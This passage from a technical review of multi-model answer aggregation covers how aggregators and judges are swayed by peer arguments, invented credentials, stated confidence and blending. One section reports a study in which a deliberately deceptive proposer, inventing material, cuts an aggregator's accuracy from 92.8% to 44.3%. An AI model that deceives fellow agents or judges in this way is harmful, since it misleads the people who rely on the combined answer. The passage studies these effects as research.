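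They also suggest that peers from the representative's own model family are more persuasive, which would mean that an answer has more influence when it resembles the aggregator's own writing. They base this partly on the finding that Qwen2.5-14B often did more damage than GPT-4o. But Gemma3-12B, from another family, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 22.2%, slightly further than Qwen2.5-14B did.

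Longer arguments lowered accuracy more, even with a single misleading peer. As the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BBQ fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on the questions whose passages contained the answer, but hardly any on the others. The longer argument could also include more false reasons, so these drops can't be attributed to length alone. Testing an equally long argument that only repeated its opening sentence would have helped separate the two effects.

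In the last experiment, three misleading peers stressed their credibility, presented formal logic or appealed to emotion. None of these styles lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score further, but Qwen2.5-14B lost up to 7 more points. The comparison probably understates the effect of rhetoric, because the baseline peers already had instructions to be persuasive and permission to invent authority.

### Whether the answer or the reasoning persuades

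A peer's message contains both an answer and an argument for it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Three small models each answered a question, then read a message from a peer that disagreed. The researchers used the probabilities each model gave to the two answers to measure how far the message moved the model from its own answer toward the peer's.

Seeing only the peer's answer multiplied Qwen3.5-9B's odds of giving that answer rather than its own by about 1.8. Seeing the peer's message without its final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that Batra and colleagues use, these effects are 0.59 and 1.31, so the reasoning accounts for 69% of their sum. For Gemma-4-E4B, the share was 60%. Both percentages probably overstate the role of reasoning somewhat, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion before the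 last line.

Hao and colleagues tested what kind of reasoning it takes to mislead a model. Their models chose a constructed wrong answer 45.5% of the time when peers only stated it and 48.3% when peers asserted it. The rate was 50.3% when peers added text that looked like reasoning but didn't help to solve the problem, and 72.4% when they gave a plausible wrong argument about the question itself. The content of a bad argument therefore swayed the models much more than assertion or the appearance of reasoning did. This would make the flawed arguments a more likely cause than the 95% in Tang and colleagues' two cases, though it can't establish what happened there.

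An aggregator may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers after reading peers' responses and made them answer immediately. In 65.4% of these cases, Qwen3.5-9B already gave the answer it would later argue for. For changes made while reconsidering alone, the figure was 22.3%. This is another reason not to rely on an aggregator's explanation of its choice.

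#### Reputation attached to identical text

Batra and colleagues also kept a peer's message the same and changed the description of its author. Each entry below is the factor by which the change multiplied the odds of the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary member of the public to a professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
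| From a poor to a strong track record on such questions | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an author with no description. It makes sense to give more weight to a track record than to a title, and a true record would be evidence. But the records in this experiment were invented, so they contained no information about which answer was right. An aggregator given unchecked descriptions such as "expert mathematician" or "most reliable model" has the same problem.

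Labelling a peer's message as the model's own earlier answer also multiplied the odds of that answer by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the message elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. This tested the effect of the label, not of a resemblance in style. When one model serves as both proposer and aggregator, a prompt that marks one of the proposals as the model's own could give that proposal an unearned advantage.

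Reputation can even override a check the judge has done itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to tools checked a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt included a false report of a problem, attributed to an "expert", the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the same work 0.70. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

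Models don't give way to every argument. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions with no correct answer. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but the models finished with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. An aggregator may be easier to sway than these debaters, because it usually hasn't already committed to an answer.

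### Why two models' "95%" may not mean the same thing

An aggregator could use the models' stated confidence to choose between conflicting answers, but this works only if a model's confidence is related to how often it is right. A model is *calibrated* if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on.

Suppose proposers A and B give different answers, both write "95%", and exactly one of them is right. A is calibrated. B is right only 60% of the time when it writes "95%". If their errors are unrelated, the odds for A's answer are

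**(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 12.7 to 1**

Suppose models A and B give different answers, exactly one of which is correct, and both state 95% confidence. When they state that confidence, A is right 95% of the time and B only 60%. If their errors are independent, the true odds are 12.7 to 1 for A, but an aggregator that takes both stated confidences at face value would treat the two answers as equally likely. If B had written "99%" with the same 60% accuracy, the aggregator would favor B by about 5 to 1, although the true odds would still be 12.7 to 1 for A.

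Real models differ in this way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. It grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for GPT-5 to 34.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was mostly near 25% or above 80%, and it was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher confidence. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't have the smallest gap, so calibration has to be measured separately from accuracy.

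Calibration may also fail to carry over from one task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the better models in ConfidenceBench, but in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where six models inferred authors' ages from their writing, it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. So did Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and a confidence score was a much better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. An aggregator that chose the answer with the highest score would therefore mostly pick the model that usually reports high confidence.

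The confidence scores that some small models give are almost useless. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy in the models it tested. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave almost every answer a confidence of 85 or more, so weighting its votes by confidence produced essentially the same results as counting them equally.

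Being calibrated on average isn't enough either. A model that writes "80%" every time and is right on 80% of questions is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the aggregator identify the wrong answers. A model can also be calibrated overall but overconfident on the questions where the proposers disagree. For example, a model might write "95%" on 1,000 questions and be right on 950. The other proposers agree with it on 900 of them, and it is right on 890 of those. They disagree with it on the other 100, and it is right on only 60. Its stated confidence is therefore 35 percentage points too high on the questions where the aggregator has to choose between answers.

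Stated confidence may not be an estimate of accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The models may still have better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy could be extracted from the models' internal states, but their stated confidence hardly followed it. An aggregator that receives only text doesn't have access to that estimate.

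### A proposer that sets out to mislead

Ordinary proposers are wrong by mistake, but Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied the extreme case of a Mixture-of-Agents system in which one model deliberately deceives the others. Their system had three proposers, three models in a middle layer and a final aggregator.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the system's length-corrected win rate was 49.2% with honest models. Making one middle-layer model deceptive lowered it to 37.9%, about the same as the aggregator model scored by itself (38.1%). These scores measure preference, so the drop doesn't show how many correct answers the system lost.

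The drop was much larger on QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. The aggregator couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the middle layer's arguments. The researchers gave the honest models the correct answer and told them to argue for it without stating it directly. When each model saw only part of the passage, one deceptive model lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no help. Removing the deceptive model, along with its part of the passage, raised accuracy by 45 points, so the damage came from what the model wrote and not from missing text.

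The damage was smaller when the other models could all read the whole passage. Each row below shows the accuracy with one dishonest or mistaken model in the middle layer:

| Aggregator | All honest | One model arguing for a wrong answer it was given | One model also attacking the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

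The model in the middle column resembles an ordinary mistaken proposer, because it had the wrong answer but no instruction to deceive. It lowered the two larger aggregators' accuracy by only about one point. The model in the last column, which could also invent material that wasn't in the passage, did far more harm. The drop from 92.8% to 44.3% therefore reflects a deliberate attack on an aggregator that can't consult the source, and it would greatly overstate the danger from one honest mistake. An honest mistake can still do considerable harm when the aggregator can't consult the source. When the passage was split between the models, removing a single mistaken one raised accuracy by 15 points with the Llama-3.1-70B aggregator and by 26 with Mixtral-8x22B.

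### What is lost when the cues are removed

If style misleads aggregators, giving every proposal the same style should help. To test this, Lee and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to rewrite the traces in plain prose while preserving their length, reasoning, equations and final answers. They then compared their judges' choices among the rewritten traces with those among the originals, again with one trace for each distinct answer.

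Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and answer pool, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest gain was from 65.0% to 70.7%, and the largest fall was from 63.7% to 60.9%. The unweighted average change was a gain of 1.4 points. Each combination had at most 220 problems, so one point is about two problems, and the judges often changed their choices when given the same prompt twice. Several of the gains and falls could therefore be chance, and the overall benefit looks small.

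The results give little evidence that judges strongly favor their own style. If Qwen3-8B had been choosing its own traces because their style was familiar, removing style differences should have especially helped it. But its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on average, compared with 3.1 for GLM-Z1-9B.

Rewriting could lower accuracy by damaging a correct argument or by removing useful information. A proposer that has found a solid proof may write more firmly than one that is guessing, and a complete solution is often longer than one with a gap. A preference for detail helps when one answer has been cut short, and all five models in *Judging the Judges* chose the complete answer in such pairs, with accuracies of 88% to 100%. The same preference can mislead when one version is merely longer. On a different set of pairs that tested this, three of the five models preferred the longer versions,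 while a Claude model leaned toward the shorter ones.

Experiments on bias hide this benefit by design. Yin and colleagues made every wrong answer confident and every right answer hesitant, so using confidence could only make a judge less accurate. In ordinary use, confident answers may be right more often. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy rose from 74.2% at the lowest level of confidence to 90.2% at the highest. *AgentFugue* (2026), a system for long research tasks, relies on this relationship and by default returns the answer of whichever agent reports the highest confidence.

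Stated confidence can help the aggregator a lot if it is calibrated. Suppose two calibrated proposers disagree, one stating 95% confidence and the other 55%, and exactly one is right. If their errors are unrelated, the odds that the more confident one is right are (0.95 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.55), or about 15.5 to 1. An aggregator that discards the numbers before reading the two answers loses that evidence.

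Whether to keep a cue therefore depends on how well it predicts correctness when the proposers disagree, and on whether it adds information beyond their arguments. Stated confidence from Claude Opus 4.6 might pass that test on some tasks, while the same number from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would probably fail it. Invented credentials and labels that name the wrong author can't pass it.

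## Weak checking and the blending of incompatible answers

A confident tone or a repeated wrong answer does little harm if the aggregator can work out for itself which answer is right. If it treats such cues as 3-to-1 evidence for an answer, they will outweigh its own check when that check is right only 60% of the time, but not when it is right 95% of the time.

An experiment in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. The model AceReason-Nemotron-14B combined answers from five proposers, with and without a note of how accurate each proposer usually was. On AIME and MMLU-Pro, where the model alone got about 38% and 52% right, the note raised its score by 4.0 and 4.7 points. On CLadder, a set of yes/no questions about cause and effect, the model alone got 71% right, and the note lowered its score by 2.4 points. The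 note therefore helped on the two benchmarks where the model scored lower alone and hurt on the one where it scored highest. But this pattern rests on only three benchmarks, and guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, so the 71% may not mean the model was stronger on CLadder.

### Solving, verifying and comparing

An aggregator can check answers by solving the question from scratch, by verifying each reasoning trace, or by comparing the traces where they diverge. An instruction to "evaluate critically" does not specify a method, so the model may mix all three in one reply.

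In **solving afresh**, the aggregator solves the problem before reading the proposals, so their style can't affect its result, and then returns the proposal that matches. This loses a correct answer whenever the aggregator's own solution is wrong, as happened with the re-solver that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K. A fresh solution from a model no stronger than the proposers is worth about one extra vote, and less if the model was also a proposer, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

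A model that solves problems well doesn't always combine answers well. Zhang and colleagues turned AIME problems into multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing scores 20%. Aya-expanse-32B got only 23% to 27% right on its own, yet it scored 65.8% when it combined 40 proposals. AceReason, the better solver, scored 31.3% with the same 40. Aya is very unlikely to have solved the problems itself, but it may not have checked the proposals either. A simple majority vote among the 40 scored 62.7%, and a vote weighted by each proposer's accuracy scored 64.4%. Aya's prompt included those accuracies, so counting votes could account for most of its score.

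**Verifying** means reading each trace by itself and looking for a mistake. This can miss a flaw when every step follows from the one before but the trace started from a wrong premise or answered a slightly different question. In the puzzle about 9,351 digits, the final "+ 1" correctly applied a standard formula, so a verifier checking that line would have passed it.

Even a fairly good verifier often fails to settle the matter. Suppose two proposers share a wrong answer and one is right. The verifier notices the flaw in 60% of wrong traces, but also rejects 10% of sound ones. If its verdicts are independent, only the correct trace survives with a probability of

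**0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 32%**

If both wrong traces contain the same flaw, and the verifier detects it in both or in neither, the chance that only the correct trace passes the check is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The rest of the time, either at least one wrong trace passes or no trace does. The aggregator then has to choose on other grounds, most obviously the vote count and the style of the traces.

**Comparing** traces can make the aggregator's task smaller, because two traces often agree for several steps and it needs to judge only the step where they diverge. It can still lose the correct answer by misjudging that step or by focusing on a difference that doesn't matter. Yang and colleagues point out that nearly identical traces offer little to compare. Comparing every pair also takes much more computation as the number of answers grows, since four answers make six pairs and ten make 45. *Joint Consistency*,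 an anonymous conference submission, describes a method that combines pairwise comparisons with separate evaluations of each trace.

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), judges that read all the traces solved a net seven more puzzle instances than a majority vote, and all seven were correct minority answers. On one puzzle, twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. The judges found that most candidates agreed on the main rule and that only what happens at the edge was in doubt. They didn't resolve that doubt, but ARC-AGI-2 accepts two guesses, so they submitted one grid for each reading of the rule. With a single guess, they might have lost the correct grid.

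None of this helps much with a bare fact. If two proposers give different dates of birth and no reasons, there are no steps to verify or compare, and solving the question afresh means trying to recall the date. An aggregator that can't recall it can only guess or follow the cues, unless it has a source to consult.

That may explain a result on Humanity's Last Exam, where web search made many more correct answers available to Gemini 3.1 Pro but didn't reduce the number it lost. Kankariya and Arık describe giving search to the four procedures that propose answers but don't mention giving it to the aggregator, which probably still had to rely on the proposers' rationales to choose between their answers.

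### Whether deliberation helps

If weak checking causes losses, telling the aggregator to reason longer should prevent some of them. Kankariya and Arık tested three prompts on the 170 questions where Gemini 3 Flash had produced a correct answer but a wrong one had more support. Each prompt included the candidate answers and their rationales.

| Instruction to the aggregator | Correct answers recovered | Recovery rate |
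|---|---|---|
| Analyze the candidates step by step, then answer | 57 | 33.5% |
| Trust your instinct and give only the answer | 49 | 28.8% |
| Synthesize the candidates, pick the best and give only the answer | 43 | 25.3% |

The deliberation prompt did best, but it beat the instinct prompt by only eight questions, which could easily be chance. Its 14-question lead over the third prompt, which Kankariya and Arık call neutral, is less likely to be chance. All the prompts were tested on the same questions, so that lead would be statistically significant if one prompt succeeded where the other failed on no more than about 50 questions, but the paper doesn't give that number. The neutral prompt isn't quite neutral, because it also forbids the model to write out any reasoning.

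Elsewhere in the paper, Kankariya and Arık attribute their system's success to the *absence* of deliberation. In the main experiment, they told the aggregator to choose a candidate without writing any further analysis, and they argue that this stopped it from overanalyzing and rejecting valid answers. That prompt recovered 56 of the same 170 answers, one fewer than the deliberative prompt. The instinct prompt, which also ruled out written deliberation, recovered 49. The gap between these two prompts is nearly as large as the gap between deliberation and instinct, and wording or chance could account for either. Gemini 3 models can also reason before they begin their visible reply, so telling them to print only the answer may not have stopped them from deliberating.

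The comparison also covers only questions where the most popular answer was wrong, so any prompt that made the aggregator reject the most popular answer more often could look better, even if it lost more correct answers on other questions. Gemini 3 Flash had another 1,029 correct answers available that no wrong answer outnumbered. If step-by-step reasoning lost 14 more of those (about 1.4%) than the neutral prompt did, its advantage would disappear. The experiment therefore gives weak support for step-by-step reasoning when a correct answer is in the minority, and no evidence about whether to use it on every question.

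### How blending loses a correct answer

A selector loses a correct answer by picking the wrong proposal. A synthesiser can also lose one by combining incompatible proposals, even if each one is correct.

Suppose Ann and Ben have to work out how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs, with one post every ten metres and one at each end. Ann divides 60 by 10, gets six gaps and adds one. Ben lists the positions 0, 10, 20 and so on to 60, and counts seven. Both answer 7. A synthesiser that takes Ben's count and then adds one, as Ann did, answers 8. It has copied two correct steps, but Ann's "add one" converts a count of gaps into a count of posts, and Ben had already counted posts. The aggregator's 4599 in the digit puzzle may be a similar mixture.

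Merging would have made sense if the user had asked how to *build* the fence. Ann might explain the spacing and Ben the depth of the holes, and both would still be right in a single reply. Many essays and summaries can be merged in the same way, because their parts depend less on each other and there are many good versions. In the blog post *The Aggregation Problem*, Shreyas Fadnavis adds that majority voting doesn't work on paragraphs, because no two are identical. But when a question has one right answer, the steps depend on each other, and a vote or a selector can return an answer unchanged.

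Blending can also turn an exact answer into a vague one. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes how a model tuned to write coherent text can cover an unresolved conflict with abstractions and softened language. Given three conflicting birth dates, a synthesiser might write "in the 2000s", which could be true but would lose the correct date. The aggregator in the documented case similarly gave only a year, though its year was also wrong.

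The same loss can occur in long documents. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) traces whether a specific detail in one agent's output survives when another agent merges several outputs. In one example, GPT-4.1 mini merged three inputs into a plan for handling data. One input required keeping raw data for 97 days and disguising personal details. The merged plan covered the technical design but left out both requirements. In another example, one of two inputs contained a rule about approved software sources, labelled as a critical security constraint, and the model wrote a complete deployment file without it. These examples show that a merged text can read well and still omit a critical requirement, but they don't show how often this happens.

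The usual prompt, from Mixture-of-Agents, may encourage blending because it has an instruction not to simply replicate the given answers. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adapted this prompt for replies with a separate final answer and added that the aggregator may agree with one of the responses. This addition is sensible, but the adapted prompt still includes the instruction not to simply replicate answers.

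#### Merging against selecting in open-ended tasks

Merging may not be best even for open-ended tasks. Maryanskyy had Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to 42 tasks, including fiction, policy questions, software design and summaries. Judges compared each system's output with a single reply from Claude Opus, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| How the system produced its output | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
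|---|---|---|
| A panel of models selected one reply | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The three proposers voted for a reply | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet merged the replies | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The independent judges' figures are fairer, because the original judges had also selected the winning replies. Selection still did much better than synthesis by those figures. Maryanskyy concludes that synthesis averages the proposals, which loses the advantage of one excellent reply. But Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote every merged reply, and the experiment didn't include Sonnet's unaided replies, so some of the deficit may come from using Sonnet as the writer rather than from merging.

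Kankariya and Arık got better results from merging on PRBench Finance, where a model grades long professional answers against an expert's list of criteria. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the merged answer scored 0.393, compared with 0.344 for the best single procedure. With Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was much smaller, from 0.327 to 0.332. Grading against a list of criteria favors an answer that collects good points from several sources. These results show that merging can improve on every individual proposal, but they don't contradict Maryanskyy's ranking, because Kankariya and Arık didn't test selection on the same answers.

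### Whether mixing different models pays

If an aggregator can't check answers well, its output depends heavily on the quality of what it reads. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025, journal version 2026) makes this its main argument against mixing models. Its alternative, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator several answers from one strong model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a two-layer mixture of the six original models scored 59.1%, while six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six, scored 65.7% with the same aggregator.

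The next experiment used questions with definite answers and three small models. Qwen2-7B was the best of them on MMLU-redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was best on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short programs, and Qwen2-Math-7B on MATH. The researchers tried 13 mixtures of six answers, always with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Range of the 13 mixtures | Repeated answers from the best model |
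|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux | 66.2% | 65.4–68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 37.0–47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 61.2–67.6% | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than the best model did alone, although ten of the 13 mixtures included that model. If that model was as accurate in the mixtures as it was alone, those ten mixtures lost its correct answer on at least 2.5% to 8.8% of the CRUX questions, depending on the mixture.

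Weak checking probably contributed to this. Qwen2-7B alone answered only 36% of CRUX correctly, so it was poorly equipped to recognise the specialist's correct answers. On MATH, it did slightly worse than the specialist even when it read only the specialist's answers. When the specialist was also the aggregator, the score rose to 52.6% on CRUX and 69.8% on MATH.

The researchers then measured how much quality and diversity each contributed. They fitted a line to about 70 pools of proposers on each benchmark:

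**score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ**

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy, diversity is roughly the number of effectively different responses, and γ is a constant. With both measures in standard deviations, the weights on quality (α) and diversity (β) were 4.5 and 1.4 on CRUX, 4.7 and 2.8 on MATH, and 2.6 and 1.8 on MMLU-redux. Quality therefore mattered more, but diversity also helped when quality stayed the same. However, mixing models usually brings in weaker ones, which lowers the average accuracy.

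When models are about equally good, the difference nearly disappears. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on MMLU-redux. A mixture of the two scored 70.7%, between the 69.0% for repeated Qwen answers and the 71.3% for repeated Llama answers. Self-MoA also requires knowing which model is best for the question. When the researchers used the best all-round model for all three benchmarks, its repeated answers averaged 59.7%, slightly below two of the mixtures, which averaged 59.9% and 60.0%.

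#### The case for complementary proposers

Zhang and colleagues argue that a proposer's value depends on what it adds to the other proposers and to the aggregator. They prove with an artificial example that the most accurate proposers aren't always the most useful. In the example, the answer to a yes/no question is yes if an odd number of three clues are yes. Two proposers each report a different clue, and the aggregator knows the third. Either report alone is no better than a coin toss as an answer, but with both reports the aggregator is always right. With any other pair of proposers, including two that are each 80% accurate, the aggregator is right at most 90% of the time.

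The experiments used eight models with five prompts each. The table compares five answers from the most accurate model with one answer from each of the eight. The majority-vote results come from the paper's appendix and appear to use the same two sets of answers.

| Benchmark | One model: aggregator | One model: vote | Eight models: aggregator | Eight models: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 34.9% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
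| CLadder | 78.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.2% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 71.9% |

Mixing answers from different models seems to beat repeated answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro by 23 points on AIME when an aggregator combines them, but by only 0.3 points when a vote does. The repeated answers evidently contained enough information for a score of 58%, but the aggregator, Aya, didn't use it. Gemini averaged about 48% alone, so Aya must have lost a correct answer on at least about 13% of the questions. The 23-point gap therefore reflects Aya's performance more than the benefits of diversity.

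Even the AIME gap is uncertain. Another appendix table, labelled with the same benchmark and aggregator but a team size of four, gives 76.6% for the repeated answers and 66.0% for the mixture. Team size doesn't affect either pool, so the two tables should match, and one of them is probably mislabelled.

Choosing proposers for how well they work together did better than both simple approaches. Zhang and colleagues' most successful method builds a team of five by repeatedly adding the model that most improves the aggregator's accuracy on 400 questions with known answers. It scored 65.4% on AIME, 81.2% on CLadder and 73.8% on MMLU-Pro, though its MMLU-Pro score was only a tenth of a point above the mixture's. On CLadder, it chose only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and left out QwQ-32B, the most accurate model. This is good evidence that individual accuracy is an incomplete guide to choosing proposers,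 though a plain vote among all eight models did just as well there.

#### Correct steps in minority traces

In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compare voting on a set of traces with synthesizing an answer from them. They favor synthesis because a trace with a wrong final answer may contain correct steps that a vote discards. They report that an aggregator reading full traces can correct the answer even when all the proposers agree, and that its changes help more often than they harm. Their results on mixing models, however, agree with those of *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Traces from one model answering reworded versions of the question led to better results than traces from different models in science, mathematics and programming.

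Correcting a unanimous wrong answer raises accuracy but doesn't prevent the loss of a correct answer, because no proposer gave one. It also doesn't prove that the aggregator used steps from the traces. As Farmanfarmaian pointed out, the aggregator may have solved the problem from scratch.

The same doubt applies to *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), whose system beat majority voting on eight of nine datasets. The exception was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers infer that the system used evidence from the agents' intermediate work. Their case studies support this for some questions, but the scores alone show only that the system did more than count answers.

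These results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, in which voting matched or beat the aggregator in five of the six comparisons above. However, their aggregators were modest models, and an aggregator has to recognise a correct step before it can use it.

#### An attempt to reconcile the findings

Maryanskyy proposes that both sides of the mixing dispute are right, for aggregators of different ability. The proposed model gives each aggregator a score *s*, which is 0 if it does no better than picking a proposal at random and 1 if it always finds the best one. The expected quality of the final output is then

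**s × (average quality of the best proposal) + (1 − s) × (average quality of all proposals)**

Mixing helps only if this accuracy exceeds that of the strongest model alone. For example, suppose the strongest model is right on 72 of 100 questions, the proposers average 60, and at least one of them is right on 84. The aggregator then needs an *s* above (72 − 60) / (84 − 60), or 0.5. Weaker proposers raise this threshold because they lower the average. The threshold falls when proposers solve different questions, because at least one of them is then right on more questions.

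This would explain why the mixtures did so badly on CRUX, where the models were very unequal and the aggregator was weak. Maryanskyy calls the account a hypothesis, and the experiment didn't repeat either of the studies that the account is meant to reconcile. The account also assumes that one model's repeated answers are practically interchangeable, so even a perfect selector gains nothing from them. That held for the Claude Opus replies in the experiment, where independent judges called every comparison a tie, but it doesn't hold for many problems with definite answers. In 11.7% of cases in Hu's programming tests, the first of five answers from the same model was wrong but another was right. A good aggregator can therefore gain from repeated answers too, and a mixture has to beat that higher score, not just the strongest model's score on a single attempt.

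## Methods that keep a correct minority answer, and what they cost

If an aggregator often fails to identify the right answer, one remedy is to select the answer with something other than a language model. For programming tasks, a computer can run each proposed program and compare its output with the expected output.

### Running the programs

Hu tried this with two kinds of test on the five programs that Qwen3.6-35B had written for each LiveCodeBench task. Public tests are the examples that come with the task. A model writes the generated tests and has to work out the expected outputs itself. With either kind, the system chooses a program that passes, or the first of the five if the tests give no usable result.

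| How the system selects | Wrong first answers corrected (of 339) | Correct first answers spoiled (of 2,089) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 235 | 0 | 8.14 |
| Generated tests | 80 | 2 | 2.70 |
| Model of the same family reads the programs | 199 | 98 | 3.50 |

Public tests did so much better because their verdicts were right more often. Hu compared the verdicts on 14,440 programs with the benchmark's official grades. Public tests matched the grades on 93.0% of programs, and generated tests on only 53.1%. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, public tests scored 0.825 and generated tests 0.248. About 72% of the first programs were correct. If the other four were about as good, approving every program without running it would have matched the official grades more often than the generated tests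 did.

A model that writes its own tests can get an expected output wrong, and a correct program then fails the test. The model can also overlook the same unusual input when writing the tests that it overlooked when writing the program.

Poor as they were, the generated tests replaced only two correct answers with wrong ones, mainly because they rarely changed which program the system chose. At least one program passed its generated tests in only 36% of cases, and otherwise the system kept the first program. This protects correct first answers but leaves most of the wrong ones in place. Selection by generated tests lost about 261 available correct answers, slightly more than the 238 that the same-family model lost.

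The 8.14 points are probably an upper limit for this approach. Hu calls the public tests a partial oracle, because some of them may also be among the official tests that determine the grade, and checked a sample of only 50 of the 1,055 tasks for this overlap. The approach also requires public tests, which many programming requests lack and which don't exist for factual questions such as someone's date of birth.

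### Discarding the weaker proposers

Where no test exists, a system can rely on how well each model has done on similar questions. This is the idea behind the switch to routing that Tang and colleagues recommend after their two documented losses. Their system keeps a bank of past questions, with each model's answers marked right or wrong, and handles a new question as follows:

1. It finds at least 50 past questions with similar wording, and asks the three models that did best on them.
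2. It narrows the past questions to the half that most resemble the new one. This time it also compares the models' answers and the lengths of those answers, since a long answer often means a hard question.
3. It gives each model a prior score, which adds up the similarity of the remaining past questions that the model got right.
4. It discards any model whose score is less than 0.8 of the highest score. If only one model remains, its answer is final. Otherwise, an aggregator combines the remaining answers.

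In the puzzle about 9,351 digits, the three proposers had prior scores of 0.357, 0.282 and 0.080. Dividing the lower two by the highest gives

**0.282 / 0.357 ≈ 0.79 and 0.080 / 0.357 ≈ 0.22**

Both are below 0.8, so the system returns the first proposer's 4598, which matches the key. The second proposer only narrowly missed the cutoff. If it had scored 0.286, the system would have kept its answer, and an aggregator would have had to choose between 4598 and 3117. The system would still have discarded the third proposer's 4599, which Tang and colleagues blame for the loss. The margin was wider on the question about the performer's date of birth, where the other two proposers scored only about half as much as the one with the correct date.

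The switch is only as good as the scores behind it. Tang and colleagues measured its effect with and without the system's two other components, which are a method for choosing the aggregator and the comparison of answers in step 2:

| Other components in use | Average score without the switch | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.83 | 64.87 |
| Choice of aggregator | 68.74 | 69.14 |
| Choice of aggregator and comparison of answers | 71.09 | 72.15 |

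The switch raised the score by 1.06 points in the full system but lowered it by almost three points when used alone. Tang and colleagues explain that without the other components, the switch had no useful measure to act on. The gain came mostly from programming, open-ended requests and short factual questions, where scores rose by about two points. The average gain on the five benchmarks of mathematics, science and academic knowledge was only 0.25 points.

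When the weaker model is right, the switch removes its correct answer before it reaches an aggregator, and no later step can recover that answer unless a remaining model also gave it. On questions that fewer than 30% of the models answered correctly, 16.5% of the discarded answers were right, compared with 30.7% of those the system kept, so discarding them raised the average quality of what the aggregator read. Tang and colleagues don't report how often a remaining model gave the same answer as a discarded correct one, so the number of correct answers lost entirely is unknown.

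Routing usually saves money because only one model answers, but this method needs three models' answers before it can compute the scores, so it saves only the aggregator's call. The need for a bank is a larger drawback. The bank held 70% of each benchmark's questions, with graded answers from ten models, and the test questions were the other 30% of the same benchmarks. A company whose users ask about something new would have a much less relevant bank.

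### Showing each answer once, then testing the choice

A system without graded past questions can still remove the misleading cues. Lee and colleagues turned their experiments on repetition and style into a complete procedure, for three models that each answer a problem three times:

1. **Check for agreement.** If all three models have the same most frequent answer, return it.
2. **Level the presentation.** Otherwise, group the reasoning traces by answer and keep one trace for each of the four most common answers at most. Have a model rewrite these traces in the same plain prose.
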